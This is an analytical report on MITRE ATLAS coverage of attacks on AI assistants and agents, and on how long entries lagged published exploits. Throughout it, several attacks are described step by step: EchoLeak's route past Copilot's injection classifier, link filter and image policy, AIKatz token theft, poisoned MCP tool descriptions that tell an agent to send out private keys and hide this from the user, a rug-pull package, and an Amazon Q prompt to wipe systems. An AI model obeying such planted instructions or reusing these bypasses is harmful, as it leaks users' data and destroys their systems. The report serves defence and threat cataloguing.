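Cursor's makers replied that the risk was the user's responsibility. Developers choose which files to add to their projects, and most accept that they should review outside code first, but they can't review text that the editor doesn't display. On 1 May 2025, GitHub added a warning on its website for files that contain hidden characters. Developers who get the file from somewhere else won't see the warning, and it doesn't cover harmful rules written in visible text.

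Restoring the rules file does not remove the script from the other files where the assistant has already written it. A team would also have to check all the code that the assistant produced while the altered file was in place.

### Reading the configuration: credentials and discovery

Attackers can also steal keys from an agent's configuration file. The agent needs these keys to use a database, an email account or a cloud service, and its operator often stores them there for convenience, although safer places exist. An attacker who copies a key can use the service directly, without the agent's restrictions.

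In the January 2026 exercise on ClawdBot, the researcher opened the exposed control panels and read the configuration as plain text. Across the installations, it contained keys for Anthropic's models, credentials for Telegram bots and Slack accounts, and links for connecting a new device to someone's Signal account. The researcher could have used these to download private conversations or send messages in the owners' names. After such a theft, the owner has to cancel every key in the file and issue new ones, because restoring the configuration would not undo the theft.

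Discover AI Agent Configuration covers an earlier step, in which the attacker learns what an agent can do. The attacker may read a dashboard or a file, or may just ask the agent what tools it has. The entry has four sub-techniques:

- Embedded Knowledge (AML.T0084.000) is about the data sources an agent can read.
- Tool Definitions (AML.T0084.001) is about its tools.
- Activation Triggers (AML.T0084.002) is about the events that start it, such as an incoming email.
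- Call Chains (AML.T0084.003), which MITRE added in March 2026, is about paths in an agent's software that lead from a user's input or a model's output to a function that runs code.

Zenity's researchers used the first three on their Copilot Studio agent. Besides its email trigger and email tool, they discovered a file listing the owners of customer accounts and a tool for reading records in Salesforce, a customer database. In their last prompt, they could then ask by name for every row of the file and every customer record.

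Operators will find discovery hard to block, because new users also ask an assistant what it can do. It is more practical to withhold these answers from strangers. The Copilot Studio agent could have done so without failing any real customer, since customers don't need the name of an internal file to get a reply to their requests.

### Altered chat history: AIKatz

A user who finds a strange memory may look through old conversations for its origin. In Manipulate User LLM Chat History, the attacker deletes or edits those conversations, or creates new ones, to hide what happened. The attacker needs either access to the victim's chat window or a token, the code an app uses to prove to the provider that a user has signed in.

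In the 2025 exercise AIKatz, the security company Lumia obtained such tokens from the desktop apps for Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker had to have access to the victim's computer already. The rest took four steps:

1. The attacker listed the programs running on the computer and picked out the AI app.
2. The attacker searched the part of the computer's working memory that the app was using and found the token there. (This is a different thing from the assistant's saved memory.)
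3. The attacker used the token to sign in to the provider's service as the victim.
4. The attacker sent prompts into the victim's ongoing conversations.

From that position, an attacker could read all the victim's chats and uploaded files, and poison a thread or the saved memory. The victim might not notice, because many desktop apps load a conversation only when the user opens it and don't show messages later added from elsewhere. The attacker could also run up the victim's bill, or send so many messages that the provider banned them.

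The evidence for editing the conversation history itself is weaker than the "demonstrated" rating suggests. For both AIKatz and the ClawdBot exercise, MITRE says the researchers' access made such edits possible, but it doesn't describe them making any.

None of the three companies treated AIKatz as a vulnerability in its own product. Anthropic closed the report as informational because the attack was local, meaning it starts on the victim's own machine. OpenAI also closed it as informational and said it was up to Microsoft to patch the behaviour. Microsoft's security team said the attack crossed no security boundary, so it didn't qualify for an entry in the public register of software flaws.

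There is a good argument for this position. An intruder who can read another program's working memory can usually also read the user's files and record what the user types, and no chat app can prevent that. The argument is weaker for lasting effects, because a company that finds an intruder on a laptop will normally wipe the machine, but a memory planted in the user's account is on the provider's servers and will still be there when the user signs in again. Even if a provider cannot prevent the token's theft, it could show users which device or session created each memory.

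### Memory Hardening (AML.M0031)

MITRE added a mitigation for memory in October 2025 and last revised it on 31 July 2026. MITRE now recommends four kinds of control, some of which would have helped much more than others in the cases above.

Access controls check who is reading or writing a memory, and keep the memories of different users, companies and agents separate. They would stop one customer from writing to another's memory, but they do little against a malicious document or button, because the victim's own assistant saves the memory during the victim's session. An attacker with a stolen token would probably also pass the check.

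Security policies limit the size of the memory and how often it can change, require checks for tampering, and set rules for keeping and deleting records. An expiry date would limit how long a planted preference could work, but the agent would also forget genuine preferences, and users would have to repeat them.

Provenance means recording where each memory came from and keeping earlier versions, so that an operator can isolate a suspicious memory or restore a good copy. It is the best control against harmless-looking text, because a planted preference differs from a real one only in its source. In the ChatGPT exercise, the record could have shown that a shared document was in the context when ChatGPT saved the false facts. OpenClaw stored web text and its owner's commands in the same form and had no such record. The "Summarize with AI" buttons are harder to handle because the prompt reaches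 the assistant as the user's own message. The record would list the user as the source unless the software also noted that a link had filled in the text.

Auditing memory means logging reads and writes and looking for unusual patterns, such as very frequent updates or an agent that repeatedly rewrites its own memory. This could expose an attack that keeps changing its instructions, but a single planted sentence about a trusted supplier would look like normal use.

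MITRE says that content filters may help but don't replace these controls. It names open-source tools that provide some of the controls, including OWASP's Agent Memory Guard and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, but gives no figures on how well the tools work.

The entry doesn't mention asking the user before the assistant saves a memory, although MITRE recommends human approval for agents' actions in general. ChatGPT told its user about the false memories only after saving them. Asking first would have let the user reject them, since they were plainly wrong. It would probably be less effective against a flattering line about a company whose article the user had just chosen to read.

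For now, users are responsible for much of the checking. Embrace the Red and Microsoft both advise people to review their saved memories regularly and delete any they don't recognise. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't use memory, so they are a sensible choice for reading a stranger's document.

The description of Memory Hardening doesn't include configuration files among the things it protects, but software teams already have tools for these. If a project keeps its rules file under version control, the team can see who changed each line and restore a clean copy. Most assistants don't offer both of these for their memories.

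## How long the entries took to follow published exploits

MITRE typically added ATLAS entries on language models and agents about nine months after a matching exploit became public. The shortest delay was 51 days and the longest was about 23 months. Delays were shorter for exploits published in 2025, and in 2026 MITRE wrote up some new attacks within days.

### The three intervals

ATLAS can respond to an exploit with a technique, a case study and a mitigation, each with its own creation date. That gives three intervals:

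- **Exploit to technique** runs from the first public account of an exploit to the creation of the technique that describes it. Until then, security teams have no shared name for the attack.
- **Exploit to case study** runs from the same starting point to the creation of ATLAS's account of that exploit. Until then, nobody can look up its steps in the catalogue.
- **Technique to mitigation** runs from the creation of a technique to the creation of a defence that MITRE links to it.

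The email worm Morris II illustrates all three intervals. The paper describing it came out on 5 March 2024. MITRE created the technique LLM Prompt Self-Replication 372 days later, on 12 March 2025, and the case study two days after that. The mitigation on guardrails has the same creation date as the technique, so the third interval is zero.

### How the pairs were chosen

A few rules keep the choice of pairs from deciding the result:

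- The technique dates from October 2023 to December 2025. It concerns language models, agents or the services that provide them, and MITRE lists generative or agentic AI among the systems at risk.
- The exploit has an ATLAS case study, and its central step is the one the technique describes. If several exploits fit, the earliest counts.
- Each exploit appears once. Otherwise Zenity's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which led to a dozen entries, would dominate.
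- The exploit is the work of one team, with a date precise to at least the month. Where only the month is known, the count starts on the 15th, which can be wrong by about two weeks either way.

These rules exclude some well-known cases. MITRE gives only a year for the attacks on Bing Chat and on the desktop apps in AIKatz. The case study on hallucinated software packages combines separate posts by two companies, so it has no single date. The Google Bard exercise repeated the image leak already shown on ChatGPT.

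Identifying an exploit's central step takes some judgement. For example, this section pairs Cato Networks' exercise on Jira with Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, which followed 132 days later. AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning would also fit and give a gap of 159 days.

### Thirteen pairs

The exploit dates come from MITRE's case studies, except for SesameOp, where the date is that of Microsoft's report.

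| Exploit and date | Technique and creation date | Days to technique | Days to case study |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathGPT, 28 January 2023 | LLM Prompt Injection, 25 October 2023 | 270 | 32 |
| ChatGPT image leak, May 2023 | LLM Response Rendering, 15 April 2025 | about 701 | about 168 |
| Gemini delayed instructions, February 2024 | Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, 4 November 2025 | about 628 | about 631 |
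| ChatGPT false memories, February 2024 | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory, 30 September 2025 | about 593 | about 631 |
| Morris II, 5 March 2024 | LLM Prompt Self-Replication, 12 March 2025 | 372 | 374 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 8 August 2024 | RAG Poisoning, 12 March 2025 | 216 | 218 |
| Slack AI, 20 August 2024 | RAG Credential Harvesting, 30 September 2025 | 406 | 444 |
| Claude Computer Use, 24 October 2024 | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation, 25 November 2025 | 397 | 463 |
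| Rules File Backdoor, 18 March 2025 | Modify AI Agent Configuration, 30 September 2025 | 196 | 234 |
| AI ClickFix, 24 May 2025 | AI Agent Clickbait, 25 November 2025 | 185 | 311 |
| Copilot Studio agent, June 2025 | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, 30 September 2025 | about 107 | about 145 |
| Jira Service Management, 19 June 2025 | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, 29 October 2025 | 132 | 141 |
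| SesameOp, 3 November 2025 | AI Service API, 24 December 2025 | 51 | 51 |
| **Median** | | **270** | **234** |

Six of the 13 technique entries followed the published exploit by more than a year. The median summarizes the delays better than the average because a few very long delays would pull the average up. But the median is imprecise with only 13 pairs, since the values on either side of it are 216 and 372 days.

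The pairs are also not fully independent, because MITRE adds entries in batches. It created the 13 techniques on eight dates, including four techniques on 30 September 2025. Much of each delay therefore depends on when MITRE added its next batch. RAG Poisoning and LLM Prompt Self-Replication have the same creation date, so their delays of 216 and 372 days differ only because researchers published the two attacks on different dates.

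If entries become ready at random times between releases, they wait half the gap on average. The October 2023 and March 2025 batches were 17 months apart, so the average wait would be eight and a half months. All six 2024 exploits in the table were published during this gap, and their median delay was 402 days. The gap explains only part of that delay, because MITRE could have covered all six in March 2025 but covered two then and the other four that autumn.

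MITRE usually added a technique and its case study close together. The exceptions include the two oldest exploits, MathGPT and the ChatGPT image leak, whose case studies were in the catalogue for about eight months and almost 18 months, respectively, before MITRE added the matching techniques. In most of the later pairs, MITRE added the technique slightly before the case study.

### SesameOp, the shortest delay

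The shortest delay followed a real espionage case. Microsoft's incident response team was investigating a system that an intruder had occupied for several months. The intruder controlled it partly through web shells, which are small programs on a server that accept commands over the web. The web shells ran these commands using tampered versions of Visual Studio utilities, which are tools for software developers. When the team checked similar utilities, it found a new backdoor, SesameOp.

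Malware usually receives its orders from a server that the attacker runs, and defenders can block that server once they know its address. The SesameOp backdoor instead fetched its orders through OpenAI's Assistants API and returned encrypted results the same way, so to someone watching the network it looked like a program using a popular AI service. It used the API only to pass messages and didn't trick a model into anything.

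Microsoft published its report on 3 November 2025. MITRE created both the case study and the technique AI Service API (AML.T0096) on 24 December, 51 days later. Zenity, which contributed to both, writes that SesameOp inspired the technique, and MITRE cites Microsoft's report in the entry. This makes it the best-supported match in the table. Most of the other matches are based on the content of the entry, and MITRE may have been working from a different example.

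MITRE dates the SesameOp case to July 2025, apparently when Microsoft found the backdoor rather than when it disclosed it publicly. Counting from mid-July would give a delay of 162 days, but MITRE had no public report to work from for about 111 of them. Microsoft's investigation and writing seem to have taken about twice as long as MITRE's response.

The speed may have had several causes. Microsoft had already done the technical analysis, the technique needed only one new entry, and an outside company helped with it. A real attacker alone doesn't seem to be enough. Ukrainian authorities reported LAMEHUG, the malware that used a language model to write its commands, in July 2025. MITRE created the matching technique, Generate Malicious Commands, on 25 November, roughly four months later. (It isn't in the table because MITRE lists only ordinary company IT as the system at risk.)

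### From technique to mitigation

The delay between a technique and a defence against it varies even more.

| Technique | Mitigation | Days |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection, 25 October 2023 | Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production, 12 January 2024 | 79 |
| LLM Prompt Injection, 25 October 2023 | Generative AI Guardrails, 12 March 2025 | 504 |
| AI Agent Tool Invocation, 25 October 2023 | AI Agent Tools Permissions Configuration, 29 October 2025 | 735 |
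| AI Agent Context Poisoning, 30 September 2025 | Memory Hardening, 29 October 2025 | 29 |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation, 25 November 2025 | Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data, 29 October 2025 | −27 |

MITRE became much quicker at pairing attacks with defences, at least for agents. It took over 16 months to add guardrails for prompt injection, but only 29 days to add memory hardening for context poisoning. By late 2025 it already had general defences for agents' tools, so a new technique could be covered from the start, which is why the last interval is negative.

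By MITRE's date for the false-memory exercise, the technique was added about 593 days after the exercise and the mitigation about 622 days after it. The 29 days between the two entries look less impressive to someone who was using ChatGPT in early 2024, because a short interval between technique and mitigation can simply mean that both were late.

The interval for prompt injection depends on what counts as a defence. MITRE links prompt injection to the January 2024 mitigation, under which operators authenticate users and monitor their queries. Counting that mitigation would give an interval of 79 days, which is fair for direct injection but misleading for indirect injection, where the signed-in user is the victim.

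The links between techniques and mitigations also have no dates, so MITRE may have added some of them years after it created the records they connect. For example, Guardrails and RAG Poisoning have the same creation date, so the interval between them is zero. But MITRE probably extended the guardrails entry to cover retrieved documents only later, in which case people defending a document index had to wait for that advice.

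MITRE has added 17 mitigations since March 2025 but has linked none of them to LLM Response Rendering or Delay Execution of LLM Instructions. Some of the 17 would help against both attacks, but a reader who follows the links from either technique won't find them.

### Errors in the dates

A record's creation date can be earlier or later than the date it became public. Three examples show how large the gap can be.

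A copy of MITRE's update page saved on 22 October 2025 lists the triggered form of prompt injection, so the file's date of 4 November is at least 13 days too late. If MITRE published the entry with the other agent entries on 30 September, the date is 35 days too late.

The error is larger for the two techniques on hallucinated software packages, which Secure AI announced 163 days before the date in the file. The same announcement included guardrails, so counting from that date would shorten the delay between prompt injection and guardrails from 504 days to 341.

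The delays could also be longer than calculated. Zenity describes AI Service API and four techniques dated 25 November 2025 as part of the first ATLAS update of 2026. If MITRE published them in January at the earliest, readers waited at least 59 days for the SesameOp technique, not 51. The delays for the techniques on clickbait and data destruction would each increase by at least 37 days. None of these changes would affect the median.

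The exploit dates are also questionable. The delay for the false-memory exercise would fall from 593 days to 503 if it were counted from mid-May 2024, around when the researcher reported it to OpenAI.

Two other case studies, not included in the table, have bigger discrepancies. MITRE dates an attack on large training datasets to June 2024 and an exercise on code execution in language-model applications to February 2025, but each case study cites a paper that first appeared more than a year before MITRE's date. These cases show that a precise-looking date can refer to a later version of the work or a conference presentation.

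The MathGPT case matters most because its interval is the median, but it was not the first public example of prompt injection. MITRE's case study cites an article on the subject that the security company NCC Group published on 5 December 2022. If we count from that article, the technique took 324 days to appear in ATLAS, and the median also rises to 324 days.

Other reasonable choices lower the median. Treating each of the dozen entries from the Copilot exercise as a separate pair would reduce it to 216 days. Adding LAMEHUG would give about 243. Adding the Bing Chat attack, based on research that Kai Greshake and colleagues published in February 2023, would give 261. Across these choices, the median stays between about seven and eleven months, so that range is safer to rely on than 270 days.

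### Exploits that never got an entry

The table includes only exploits that eventually received an ATLAS technique. Leaving out those that never received one makes ATLAS look faster than it was.

A few missing exploits could raise the median delay substantially. If researchers had published four more comparable attacks for which MITRE never created a technique, those attacks would have no measurable delay but would belong at the slow end of the list. Adding them would move the median from the seventh value to the ninth, from 270 days to 397. Nobody has a full list of published exploits, so the number of missing attacks is unknown.

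Requiring a case study narrows the sample further. MITRE chooses which attacks to write up and probably prefers ones that illustrate its existing entries. An exploit that fits nothing in the catalogue is harder to write up, since each step in a case study must correspond to a technique.

The table also leaves out slower responses to 2025 exploits, because it includes only techniques added before 2026. An exploit from June 2025, for example, could appear only if MITRE responded within about six months. MITRE did not add some attacks until 2026, and the next section covers what was missing at the end of 2025.

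### Whether an older entry already covered the attack

ATLAS often covered parts of an attack before it added a technique specific to that attack, so the strictest reading of the table can overstate the delay. For example, LLM Response Rendering, which describes how the data gets out in the ChatGPT image leak, was added about 701 days after the exploit was published. But the attack began with a prompt on a web page and revealed a private conversation, and ATLAS had techniques for both indirect prompt injection and data leakage from 25 October 2023. If those count, the delay falls to about 163 days.

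The effect is even greater for later exploits. The ATLAS entry for indirect prompt injection was already 288 days old when Zenity demonstrated its attack on Copilot. Ten of the 13 exploits in the table used an injected prompt and came after October 2023. On the broad reading, ATLAS covered each of the ten on the day it became public, and the techniques added later only refined the description.

Refinement accounts for part of the delay, but it is more useful for some entries than others. An operator who knew only that ChatGPT could be vulnerable to indirect injection would not have known to restrict where the chat window loads images from. Similarly, without the memory entry, a team that knew only about injection might close a suspicious conversation and leave the planted memory in place. The narrow reading is fairer for techniques like these.

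AI Agent Clickbait adds much less. A team that had prepared for indirect injection lost little during the 185 days before it arrived.

The broad reading also becomes less useful over time. Indirect injection is so general that it could cover almost any future attack on an agent. ATLAS would then always count as up to date, so this reading would be of little use for detecting delays.

### Whether waiting was intended

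ATLAS is meant to record attacks that people have observed or demonstrated rather than hypothetical ones, so some delay is expected. A memory technique would have been speculative if MITRE had created it when OpenAI first announced its memory feature.

This explains the time before an exploit, though, while the table measures the time after the exploit became public. By then a demonstration exists, and ATLAS's lowest maturity rating requires only that an attack has worked in a research setting. MITRE also didn't wait to finish its own case studies of the attacks, since in 11 of the 13 pairs it created the technique before the case study or on the same day.

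A better argument for waiting is that early categories can be wrong. MITRE added LLM Plugin Compromise about 163 days after the exercise on ChatGPT's plugins, one of its quicker responses, but had to rename it less than two years later. Renaming an entry creates work for companies that have built reports and detection rules around it, and withdrawing one creates more. If MITRE had waited a few more months and seen a few more examples, it might have chosen a name that lasted.

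Waiting also gives time to check a claim and hear from the product's maker. GitHub added its warning about hidden text six weeks after the Rules File Backdoor became public, so a case study written in the first week would have missed it. But the actual case study took 234 days, much longer than six weeks.

These arguments could justify a delay of a few months. They don't explain why MITRE took about 20 months to add delayed instructions and false memories, which one researcher had demonstrated on widely used products in early 2024. By March 2025 MITRE had created techniques from a later attack on Copilot, so it was not waiting for the field to settle. More likely, partners brought it some attacks before others. The March batch came largely from Zenity's own exercise, and MITRE added techniques from Embrace the Red's 2024 work later.

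Because the original accounts were public, someone who followed security research could have read about planted memories more than a year before ATLAS had a name for them. The delay probably most affected those who use ATLAS as a checklist, such as a company deciding what to test before it launches an assistant.

### Whether the delay shortened by 2026

The median delay between an exploit's publication and the matching technique was 402 days for exploits from 2024 and 132 days for those from 2025. The two medians can't be compared fairly, because the cut-off at the end of 2025 excluded the slowest responses to the 2025 exploits.

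A fairer comparison counts how many exploits received a technique within the same fixed period. The July 2026 edition of ATLAS allows at least 270 days of follow-up for every exploit in the table. The sample can also include three more exploits from 2025, because MITRE created matching techniques in early 2026, after about 196, 199 and 363 days. One of the six exploits from 2024 received a technique within 270 days, compared with seven of the eight from 2025. The groups are small, but the difference is large and the cut-off no longer explains it. Both groups still exclude exploits with no technique.

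For 2026, case studies are a better measure of the delay than techniques, because ATLAS now has so many techniques that existing ones often cover a new attack. The attack still needs its own case study. MITRE created 23 case studies in the first seven months of 2026. Eight describe attacks from that year, with a median delay of 24 days. The longest delay was 133 days, for an exercise that used AI assistants to relay commands to malware.

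This figure needs the same correction, since the delay recorded by the end of July for an attack from February 2026 can't be more than about six months. A simple correction is to count, for each year, the attacks from January to July that had a case study by 31 July of that year.

| Year | Attacks from January to July with a case study by 31 July |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 |
| 2024 | 0 |
| 2025 | 1 |
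| 2026 | 8 |

MITRE later wrote up at least 12 other attacks from the same seven months, so the low count for 2025 wasn't due to a shortage of attacks. MITRE was therefore responding to some new attacks much faster in 2026.

Half of the improvement comes from four case studies on one product, the agent OpenClaw, which MITRE created on 6 February 2026, between three and 12 days after the attacks. OpenClaw was attracting a lot of attention, and the four cases shared much of the same background. The median delay for the other four attacks of 2026 is 55 days, still far below the delays of 2025.

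One entry predates the exploit that best illustrates it. AI Agent (AML.T0108) covers using a victim's agent to relay an attacker's commands. MITRE created it on 30 January, and HiddenLayer's demonstration on OpenClaw is dated 3 February. MITRE may have seen the work in advance or started the entry from an earlier idea.

Changes in how MITRE works could explain the speed. Cunningham and Dotter describe a move to monthly releases and a faster process for investigating major events, which produced the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report. Most of the 2026 entries in the file are dated near the end of a month, which fits this account. Monthly releases remove the long pauses between batches, so a finished entry waits about two weeks on average, but someone still has to notice the attack and write it up first.

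The older attacks show that this second part remained slow. Fifteen of the 23 case studies from 2026 concern attacks from 2024 or 2025, with a median delay of 359 days. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, had a delay of about 411 days, even though Copilot is one of the most widely used workplace assistants. Because of this backlog, the median for all 23 is 309 days, not much below the 363 days for the 20 case studies from 2025 with usable dates.

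The overall figure is a poor guide to how quickly MITRE handles new attacks because it includes the backlog. Each old case MITRE adds makes ATLAS more complete but also makes it look slower. The eight new cases are also a poor guide, because they are the ones MITRE chose to handle quickly. A firmer answer will have to wait until the less prominent attacks of 2026 have either been added to the catalogue or gone a year without being added.

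## What the entries still missed at the end of 2025

At the end of 2025, ATLAS covered nearly every step of an attack in which planted text makes an assistant leak data. Its coverage was much weaker for attacks in which the attacker supplies the tool or controls the agent. It had no dedicated entry for poisoned tools, for updates that turn a trusted tool malicious, for agents that an attacker launches on a victim's machine, or for hijacked agents that relay an attacker's commands. MITRE added entries for all four between January and March 2026.

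### EchoLeak against the entries of June 2025

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a good test because it combined many steps against a widely used product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The victim only had to use Copilot as usual. The security company Aim built the attack in January 2025 and published it on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed Copilot. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5.

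Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how the attack got past Microsoft's controls:

1. The email read like a request to a human colleague, so Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections let it through. It also told Copilot not to mention the email in its answer.
2. Copilot's output filter removed links written in the usual format, with the address right after the link text. The researchers had Copilot put the address on a separate line at the end, which the filter missed.
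3. A link would still have needed a click, so they switched to an image, which loads by itself. The content security policy blocked images from unknown servers.
4. The policy did allow a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web pages to preview them. The researchers put their own address inside a Teams address, and Microsoft's service delivered the data to them.

In June 2026 MITRE divided the attack into 12 steps and labelled each one. The table shows which of those labels existed in June 2025. MITRE's list of updates shows no release between April and August 2025, so the catalogue in June was still the April version.

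| Step | MITRE's label | Fit in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Write the injection | LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) | Good |
| Word the email so that Copilot will retrieve it | Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) | Good |
| Set up a server to receive the data | Stage Capabilities (AML.T0079) | Good |
| Send the email | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | No such entry until October 2025 |
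| Disguise the instructions as business text | LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) | Good |
| The email enters the index | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Good |
| Copilot retrieves the email and follows it | LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered (AML.T0051.002) | No such entry until autumn 2025 |
| Copilot gathers private data | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases (AML.T0085.000) | No such entry until September 2025 |
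| Hide the source and get past the link filter | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (AML.T0067) | Loose |
| The answer loads an image | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | Good |
| Teams passes on the request | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) | Loose |
| The company suffers harm | External Harms (AML.T0048) | Good |

Nine of the 12 labels existed, and seven of those fitted well. Older entries could have been used in place of the three that were missing. Indirect prompt injection describes the seventh step at least as well as the triggered form does, since the user's own question brought the email into the context. LLM Data Leakage fits the eighth step because it covers data from connected systems. Phishing was the nearest substitute for sending the email, but it fits loosely because phishing has to fool a person and nobody had to read this email. RAG Poisoning also covers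 part of sending the email, because it includes putting documents where the software will index them.

The loose fits are a bigger problem because they concern what was new about EchoLeak. The entry on trusted output components is about making an answer look trustworthy to a user, so it covers hiding the source but not getting a link past a filter. The exfiltration entry could apply to almost any data theft over a network.

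Reddy and Gujral also matched the attack to lists from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software risks. They classed the Teams step as server-side request forgery, a category from OWASP's list for web applications in which an attacker gets a trusted server to fetch an address. That category helps defenders look for services on the allowed list that will fetch anything they are given. ATLAS had no equivalent. In January 2026 MITRE added Exploitation for Defense Evasion (AML.T0107) from ATT&CK, which covers the use of software flaws to bypass security features, but did not apply it to EchoLeak that June.

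The test's result depends heavily on which month's catalogue is used. In January 2025, when Aim built the attack, only two of the 12 labels existed, the general ones for exfiltration and harm. An analyst would have had to rely on the 2023 entries for indirect injection and data leakage. The test also makes ATLAS look slightly better than it was, because MITRE has since edited many of the descriptions and chose its labels a year later from the finished catalogue.

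ATLAS covered ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT, less well. Researchers reported it in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an email with hidden instructions that told ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to find private data in a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The agent made the request from OpenAI's side, so the victim's browser and company might have had no record of it. LLM Response Rendering doesn't fit, because no image had to load on the user's screen. The best match is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, which MITRE created on 30 September. In June an analyst would have had to use the less specific entry then called LLM Plugin Compromise.

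### Attacks of 2025 with entries from 2026

For some attacks from 2025, the technique that describes the central step arrived only the following year.

| Attack | Date | Entry | Created | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs' poisoned MCP tool | 1 April 2025 | AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) | 30 March 2026 | 363 |
| Amazon Q extension | 13 July 2025 | Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103) | 28 January 2026 | 199 |
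| Lenovo's customer service chatbot | 18 August 2025 | Steal Web Session Cookie (AML.T0113) | 30 June 2026 | 316 |
| Malicious Postmark package | September 2025 | AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109) | 30 March 2026 | about 196 |

The Amazon Q delay is measured from the day the attacker changed the code. Measured from 23 July, when Amazon acknowledged the problem, it was 189 days.

The Lenovo gap is the least serious. Stealing a session cookie is an old attack on websites, and ATT&CK already had an entry for it that MITRE could copy. The other three gaps are specific to agents.

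If Zenity's later dates for five techniques are right, ATLAS also had no entries on 31 December 2025 for luring web-browsing agents, poisoning the data that tools read, or using tools to steal passwords or destroy data.

### Tool poisoning in three forms

A poisoned tool claims to do something harmless but contains text or code that serves an attacker. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the problem in April 2025 with a tool on a remote MCP server. MITRE describes how it worked:

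1. The researchers hid instructions in the tool's description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does.
2. The victim connected an agent to the server, and the description entered the agent's context.
3. When the victim asked for something the tool could do, the agent first read two files on the victim's computer. One held a private key for logging in to other machines, and the other often holds passwords for other MCP servers.
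4. The agent put the contents of the files into an unnecessary input field and called the tool. This sent them to the researchers' server.

The description also told the agent to conceal the extra steps from the user.

ATLAS had an entry for indirect prompt injection in 2023, and it covers the moment when an agent obeys instructions planted in a tool's description. But a defender who associates injections with emails and web pages could easily overlook the description, which enters the context before the agent has read any outside document and comes from an approved tool. An operator who restricts tools only after untrusted data arrives would probably not count the description as untrusted.

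In July 2026 MITRE split the entry into three sub-techniques.

| Form | What the attacker alters | Must the model be misled? | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition and Instructions (AML.T0110.000) | The description, input fields or instructions that the model reads | Yes | Demonstrated |
| Implementation (AML.T0110.001) | The code that runs when the agent calls the tool | No | Realized |
| Runtime Response (AML.T0110.002) | The results that the tool sends back | Yes | Feasible |

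A tool with a poisoned definition can do harm without running. Suppose an agent has a trusted email tool and a new tool that tells jokes. The joke tool's description could include an instruction to copy every email to a certain address "for delivery checks". The model reads both descriptions together and may follow that instruction when it uses the email tool. MITRE calls this tool shadowing. A person who reviews the joke tool may not see the instruction, because some software shows users a shorter description than the model gets.

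In the implementation form, the attack can succeed even when the model behaves correctly. The agent calls a tool to send an email, and hidden code in the tool also sends a copy to the attacker. Training the model to recognise injections does not prevent this, so someone has to inspect the code or notice the extra recipient.

In the runtime form, the description and the agent's request may both be harmless, but the malicious tool mixes instructions or false information into its results. A currency converter could return the correct rate along with a fake error message containing an instruction to upload a file. Reviewing the tool before installation is a weak defence if it runs on someone else's server, because the owner can change the results at any time.

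The three forms therefore need different checks, and one general entry would have hidden this. The split came 486 days after Invariant Labs' demonstration.

An earlier entry may have covered part of the subject. The online guide *MITRE ATLAS*, which gets its version details mainly from Vectra AI, lists "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool" in the February 2026 release. The July file has no technique with that name, but it skips the number AML.T0104, which would fall between entries from 28 and 30 January, and it has a newer sub-technique for publishing poisoned tools. If the guide is right, the wait was about ten months instead of 12.

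In January 2026, the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly showed how quickly a poisoned tool can reach real users by publishing a skill, a package of instructions for agents, on the registry ClawdHub. One of its files told the agent to run a command that contacted O'Reilly's server. The skill otherwise only warned its users. In the first eight hours, 16 people downloaded and ran it. O'Reilly had used a script to inflate the download count, and the registry didn't display every file in a package. According to MITRE, Claude Code asked for confirmation before running the command, but the server's address looked like the registry's own.

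### Postmark: a trusted tool turns malicious

The first real attack in ATLAS that used a poisoned MCP tool involved Postmark, a service companies use to send email. Postmark had not registered the name postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of software packages, so someone else registered it and published working copies of Postmark's MCP server, which reached more than 1,000 downloads a week. Version 1.0.16 then added a hidden recipient to every email it sent. Koi Research, a security group, reported the attack in September 2025.

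MITRE calls this kind of attack a rug pull. It works because people usually inspect a tool when they first choose it and pay less attention to updates. A company could have read every line of the earlier versions, found nothing wrong, and still installed the malicious one automatically.

At the end of 2025, ATLAS covered most of this attack in general terms, with entries for impersonation, for tampering with software that a victim installs, and for sending data out through an agent's tool. It had no entry for the waiting period, the part that should change what a defender does. A company can pin its tools to a version it has checked and review each update before installing it, though this also delays security fixes.

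Removing the package from the registry does not remove it from computers that already have it. MITRE gives the number of downloads but not the number of companies that lost email. The first is a poor estimate of the second because automated systems often download the same package many times.

### Amazon Q: an agent that the attacker launches

The attacker in the July 2025 Amazon Q incident tried to start a new agent instead of misleading one that was already running. The altered extension was meant to launch the agent with every tool trusted and all questions to the user turned off. In the prompt, the attacker instructed the agent to clean the system "to a near-factory state", starting with the user's home directory, and then to use stored cloud accounts to delete servers, files and user accounts.

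The code never ran, but the design deserved an entry because older entries describe it badly. MITRE labels the prompt as a direct injection, but nobody else had given this agent instructions for the attacker to override. Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103) fits much better and suggests a different defence. Limiting which programs may start an agent with full permissions might help, whereas training the model to distrust planted text would not.

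MITRE adds that an attacker has less control over an agent launched this way, because the agent chooses how to reach the goal. Ordinary malware would have deleted the same files more predictably. But with an agent, the attacker doesn't need to know in advance what is on the machine, and a scanner that checks for known malicious commands may find only a paragraph of English.

### Agents as command channels

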